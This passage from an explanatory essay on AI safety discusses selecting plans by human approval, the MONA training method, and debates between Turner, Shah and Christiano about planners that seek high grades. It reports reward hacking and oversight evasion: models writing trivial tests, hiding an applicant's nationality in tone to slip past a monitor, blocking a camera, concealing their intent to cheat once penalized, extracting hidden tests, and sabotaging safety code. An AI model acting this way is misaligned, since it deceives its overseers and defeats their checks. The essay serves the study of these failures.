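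This limits search because training no longer selects among complete sequences by their outcomes. With ten options at each of twenty steps, ordinary training can select among 10^20 sequences, while training with MONA selects among ten options twenty separate times. Those choices can still form a harmful sequence by accident, but training doesn't favor the sequence for its final score.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

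- **Programming:** a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests.
- **Loan decisions:** a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then made decisions based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
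- **A camera:** an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the task. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The loan experiment also included a monitor that penalized any mention of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded those mentions instead, and the model still hid the nationality, so the penalty didn't cause the concealment. The researchers think the model tended not to mention nationality even before training.

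On the grid, the agent blocked the camera more often when it was trained with a longer horizon. But when the overseer's forecasts were less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. A short horizon therefore works best when the overseer's forecasts are accurate.

The overseer also has to judge without seeing results. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished each task, and approval depended on how well the copy did. The first model learned to pass the nationality to the copy through its tone, even though its own training was still short-sighted. Trying to improve approval by waiting for outcomes is therefore risky, although ratings given after the purchase led to much better advice in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues.

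However, MONA would not stop the directors from choosing the department ranking. It prevents schemes that need several steps, but the ranking can win approval as a single proposal. A planner that learns from ratings of separate, complete plans is already short-sighted in the way MONA requires. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't solve single-step problems, and that the planner still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Splitting the ranking into monthly steps wouldn't help much, because the loss of near-miss reports in any one month would be even harder to notice.

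### Later tests of MONA

The only published follow-up experiment on MONA seems to be *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). Heath first confirmed the original contrast in the data the DeepMind team had released for the grid. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

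Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple models trained to predict good and bad behavior. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that MONA stays safe with an imperfect overseer, because an agent that has learned almost nothing can't cheat either. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a useful agent or brought the cheating back.

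### What caution costs

MONA would probably have kept the Go program AlphaGo from learning its most famous move, move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to top players, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game, so a human overseer would have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues show that MONA can find the best strategy if the overseer's forecasts are perfect, and that it can do better than copying an expert. But it can't learn to prefer a step whose value the overseer doesn't see. For this reason, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose cheating people could still mostly detect and correct.

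The drawback of stopping early is clearest when approval errors follow a bell curve, because searching longer isn't dangerous in that case. With the well-evidenced charities from the earlier example, accepting the first one whose estimate is in the top tenth saves 157 lives on average. Choosing the best of ten takes about the same effort and saves 138. But choosing the best of a thousand saves 290, which is 133 more than stopping early.

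The hospital directors can't tell from the approval scores whether they are in that case, so how much they should search depends on how much damage a bad plan could do. A poor evening schedule is easy to reverse, so they could compare many schedules. They have more reason to settle for an acceptable plan when a mistake would kill patients before anyone noticed it.

Competition makes caution harder to keep up. Suppose one hospital group takes the first acceptable plan and a rival chooses the best of a thousand. The rival may announce shorter waits within months, while any loss of near-miss reports takes two years to matter. By then, the cautious group may have lost patients and funding, and its directors may have lost their jobs.

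Both groups might be better off if they agreed to limit their searches. But an outsider who sees only the final plan can't tell whether the planner considered ten drafts or ten thousand, so either group could break the agreement without much risk.

### When the search happened during training

A small search protects people only if no earlier process, such as training, has favored drafts that win approval. In the hospital example, five rounds of training on approval raised the share of proposals that ranked departments from 10% to 78%, so even directors who take the first proposal they see will usually get one that ranks departments.

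The same thing can happen with very rare plans. In the first table, someone who takes the first acceptable plan gets a deceptive one about 0.01% of the time. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of deceptive plans relative to acceptable harmless ones. After ten rounds, the first acceptable plan is deceptive about 9% of the time, nearly as often as the best of a million plans was before training. After fourteen rounds, it is deceptive 62% of the time.

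Armstrong attached a condition to his 25 decisions that covers this problem. Some of the decisions might be about which AIs to switch on, and he called it "absolutely crucial" that none of those AIs was trying to produce worlds that would pass inspection. If one was, it could search far more widely for ways to impress people, even though they would compare only 33 million futures.

Developers could meet a similar condition by taking drafts from a model that has never been trained on people's approval of plans. Such a model would be less useful, because that training also teaches a planner to follow instructions and avoid harms that people can describe. If developers use a planner trained on approval, they would have to limit the training as well as the number of drafts, because the training has already selected for plans that people approve.

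## Planners that aim at approval and planners that aim at results

Training on approval makes a planner propose plans that people like, but doesn't determine why it proposes them. Suppose two AI planners were trained on the hospital directors' ratings. One aims to have patients seen quickly and treated safely, while the other aims to get high ratings. They might propose the same evening appointments for years, because good plans usually get good ratings.

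When both planners find that the directors never ask about near-miss reports, the one that aims at patient safety has a reason to raise the subject, while the one that aims at high ratings has learned that a plan can save staff time on these reports without losing points.

The five premises describe what happens when people select plans by approval, whatever the planner aims at. A planner that aims at approval adds its own search for plans that reviewers misjudge.

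### Two children

Alex Turner, the safety researcher who advises against adding graders, argued against planners that aim at approval in two essays from 2022. In the second, *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he returns to the example of a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can change what he wants in one of two ways, making him either an "evaluation-child", who wants to do whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well, or a "value-child", who wants to work hard and behave well.

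At first both boys do their homework. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates any plan that keeps her son near the gym, and he starts to work a little less and spend more time there. Much later, he discovers that if he drew certain strange symbols on a blackboard and tilted his head 63 degrees, his model of his mother would return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. He chooses that plan because all he wants is a high rating.

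Value-child can also make terrible mistakes. A commenter imagined him reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agrees that this could happen, but value-child would be making the mistake by accident. He has good reason to avoid it, since he couldn't do his homework if the operation killed him. Evaluation-child deliberately looks for errors because they get the highest ratings.

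Evaluation-child consults his own prediction of his mother's judgment, so this can go wrong even if he never interferes with her actual judgment. Turner makes the same point about a planner that aims for plans Albert Einstein would have rated highly after thinking about them for a while. Nobody can bribe or threaten Einstein now, but the planner could still search for a plan that would have fooled him.

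### Why a better grader doesn't fix the design

Turner calls the part of a system that proposes plans the *actor* and the part that rates them the *grader*. In the design he criticizes, developers build the best grader they can and then make the actor aim for high grades. The optimizer's curse already leads a wide search toward overrated plans, and this actor also has a reason to seek them out.

A better grader makes fewer mistakes, but this mainly protects people against a planner that runs into mistakes by chance. It gives less protection against a planner that can search for them, just as a lock that opens for one combination in a million keeps out someone who guesses but not someone who can work out the combination from the mechanism.

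Turner concludes that the problem comes from the design and not from the particular goal. He thinks simple goals aren't much easier to grade than complex human values, because a powerful enough planner that aims to make a judge believe it has planted flowers, or moved one strawberry, can also search for ways to fool that judge.

He also compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white. Both would make diamonds if they became immensely capable, but an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond production might make none. So Turner doesn't regard the evaluation of a thing as a slightly inaccurate version of the thing, in the way that a pink diamond is a slightly inaccurate version of a white one.

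Turner is about 95% confident that people will not train a grader that is secure against planners of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the planner. These figures are his own judgment and are not based on experiments. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the planner can't exploit its remaining errors. Shah would also let the grader see the reasoning behind a plan, and perhaps the planner's whole training history, but this would help only with harms the planner had thought of.

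Turner allows for two exceptions. The first is a planner with very few possible actions, which leaves little room for anything that fools the grader. The second is a grader that gives credit only to plans people have approved in advance. If one exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum scores 1 and every other plan scores 0, the highest-scoring plan is the intended one.

The hospital directors could use the second exception by writing five schedules themselves and asking the AI to pick one. They lose that protection when they want a plan they couldn't have written. Turner thinks that even three paragraphs of English, about the length of a half-page summary, leave enough room for seriously misleading proposals.

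### Christiano's approval-directed agents

Turner names *approval-directed agents* among the designs he rejects. Paul Christiano proposes them in *Approval directed agents* as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. In his example, an agent called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating.

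Arthur sounds a lot like evaluation-child, but Christiano points out that Arthur has no built-in reason to manipulate Hugh's ratings. Suppose Arthur can either flatter Hugh or give him an honest answer. Flattery would put Hugh in a good mood and raise all his ratings by 0.2, but in any mood he rates honesty 0.1 higher than flattery. The table fills in Christiano's example with invented ratings.

| What Arthur does | Hugh's rating of flattery | Hugh's rating of honesty |
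|---|---|---|
| Flatters | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Answers honestly | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that wanted the highest rating would flatter Hugh, because it would get 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares the two actions within each row. Honesty scores higher in both rows, so he answers honestly.

This requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur doesn't take. Developers can arrange that in training by asking for a rating of one action while the agent carries out another. Hugh might still approve of being manipulated, or someone might take over Hugh's role and approve of the actions that helped them do it. Christiano suggests making each action too small to contain an entire takeover.

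Christiano has other reasons for preferring this design. Developers who give a machine a permanent goal have to get it right, whereas Hugh can change his mind and Arthur will follow. People can also begin with a simple agent and a simple overseer, then use the agent's help to oversee a more capable one. He also expects the design's failures to be mild. If Arthur becomes smarter than Hugh expects, Arthur can't use all of his intelligence to make excellent plans, but people can notice this problem and correct it by trial and error.

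Turner quotes that last claim to contrast it with his own expectation that a smart Arthur will find and choose actions that Hugh greatly overrates. The flattery example doesn't answer this, because preventing interference with how someone judges doesn't improve their judgment. The directors might consider a weekly ranking of departments at length, in a neutral mood, and still overrate it.

Christiano's case is strongest when each action is small and Hugh can see what it will do, while Turner's is strongest when a single "action" is a two-year hospital plan. Google DeepMind's MONA also relies on an overseer's approval of small steps, but David Lindner, one of its developers, agreed on the podcast AXRP (2025) that it mostly addresses bad behavior that training rewards. A planner could also have a bad goal that training never rewarded.

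### Doesn't every planner follow a grade?

Several people replied to Turner that any planner has to compare its options somehow, and that comparing them amounts to grading them. One respondent thought that human brains choose plans roughly this way, and that a capable AI would have to do the same.

Turner answers that using a grade to choose a plan is different from aiming for a high grade. If he thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he wants to have fun. Someone who only wanted the plan Turner would rate as most fun would also accept one that tricked him into a high rating, even if the day was miserable.

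Shah tested this distinction on Turner's own sketch of a planner that wants diamonds. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing and thinks of five changes. It adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, then repeats the process until it finds no change that it predicts will help. Shah asked why this doesn't count as seeking a high grade, since every step raises the output of the part that predicts diamonds.

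Turner replied that it matters where the five changes come from. A planner that learned by making diamonds will think of better ways to make diamonds, while one that learned by raising a grader's output will think of studying the grader. Similarly, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman come up with different plans before either compares any.

That answer is reasonable, but Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about how to define the distinction exactly. He had examples of both kinds of planner but no rule that sorted every case. This makes his advice harder to follow, because developers have no exact definition to check a design against.

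Turner also says that he usually considers at most three plans, which is nothing like searching all possible plans for the highest score. Shah doesn't think a short list is safe in itself, because something had to produce the three plans. He goes through four reasons why they might be safe:

| Why a short list might be safe | Shah's doubt |
|---|---|
| The plans resemble ones that people or AIs have already tried | People will eventually want new kinds of plans |
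| The plans come from a safe subset | Someone has to say what the subset is and why the planner stays in it |
| The planner's good values produced them | The values may be subtly wrong |
| Nothing selected them strongly | The planner probably isn't very capable |

The last reason also fails for a planner trained on approval, because the training has already selected its plans.

Another critic, Wei Dai, objected that people have values of their own and still fall for scams and join cults. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that most such cases involve someone else trying to win people over. Wei Dai thinks many crazy ideologies come from people who sincerely tried to answer hard questions. If so, a planner that never tries to fool itself could still convince itself that a bad plan is good, much as the directors could have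 invented the department ranking without help.

### How do you give a planner the right goal?

Even if value-child is the better design, the mother may not succeed in producing him. Shah asks why she wouldn't instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenging things that require hard work, and so signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

Turner proposes building an AI that makes diamonds by taking a model that has already learned about the world and rewarding it when it collects diamonds. Shah replies that a trainer might once mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the AI for it. The AI could then come to value pictures of diamonds. Or it might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and fill the universe with clear quartz.

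Turner thinks values can be inexact without being disastrous. For example, if one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well at school. In his account, values influence a planner's decisions, and the planner isn't searching for ways to satisfy them on a technicality. But a grader has to withstand every plan a grade-seeking planner can think of.

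This works for the two students, but not for the quartz. An AI that values the wrong thing will pursue it skillfully, and from its own point of view it isn't exploiting a mistake. One participant suggested that grade-seeking planners are still worse because they have two gaps instead of one. Any planner may fail to learn the intended goal, but a grade-seeking planner also aims at an evaluation of diamonds, which differs from actual diamonds. Shah answered that the size of the gaps matters more than their number. He also thinks the same tools close both, since a trainer who can't recognize a fake diamond will reward it.

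The hospital directors could easily make this error by praising the planner whenever the number of reported mistakes falls. The planner may come to value a low number of reported mistakes, and then sincerely propose the department ranking. It would not be seeking the directors' approval, but the patients would be no better off.

Even when the planner has the right goal, the directors still select among its drafts. Suppose one draft in ten has a hidden harm that makes it outscore all the harmless ones, and a planner whose goal is to help patients cuts this to one in a hundred. The table shows how often the directors choose a harmful draft.

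| Drafts compared | Planner that doesn't care about patients | Planner that does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

The better planner helps in every row. But if the directors ask it for fifty drafts and pick their favorite, they get a worse result than if they had taken the other planner's first draft.

### Do models trained on grades come to pursue them?

Turner's essays criticize planners that aim for high grades. He doesn't object to grading a model during training, because he thinks rewards strengthen whatever thinking led to them and don't necessarily make the model seek rewards. He even expects methods such as debate to produce planners with direct goals. Shah also thinks most AI systems in the near to medium term will have direct goals.

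There is still reason to worry. A model that understands how people grade it is more likely to get a high grade if it thinks about the grade, so training will strengthen that habit too.

Some models do plan for approval rather than results. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a model in training on programming tasks had learned to pass tests without solving the problems, for example by making the program quit before the tests ran. Its written reasoning sometimes explicitly stated that it intended to cheat. When the researchers also penalized such statements, the model learned to cheat without writing them down.

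Rewarding only good results doesn't reliably prevent this. In an August 2025 experiment, Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues told a model to exploit the tests in programming problems, then threw away every answer that did. They removed the instruction and trained the model on the remaining honest answers. Afterward, the model exploited tests more often than before. The reasoning that came with the honest answers still focused on the tests, and the model seems to have learned from it. This is a problem for producing value-child by rewarding hard work, because a child who worked hard for the wrong reason can also be rewarded.

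Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also behaved worse elsewhere, including by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the models still cheated, but most of the other bad behavior disappeared. Models in both versions earned high scores by cheating, so the difference in their other behavior came from how the instructions described the cheating. This supports Turner's view that a reward doesn't determine a goal by itself, though it is less reassuring about what the goal will be.

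The 2026 evidence is harder to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden tests and source code. A model aiming for a high score would do this, but so might one that had only picked up the habit in training. The prosecutor model that invented evidence became more persuasive while getting worse at recognizing its own inventions, so it may not have been aiming to create a false impression.

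One way to tell a habit from a goal is to change the grader so that the old trick stops working. A model with only a habit would keep using the trick, while a model with the goal of getting a high grade would look for a new one. None of these results settles which is more common, and a model could have some of each.

The hospital directors could also check whether the planner volunteers bad news, such as near-miss reports, even when doing so lowers its rating. A planner that does this probably isn't aiming only at its rating. But the check stops working once the directors start to reward candor, because a planner that aims at approval would then volunteer bad news too, and could choose which bad news to share.
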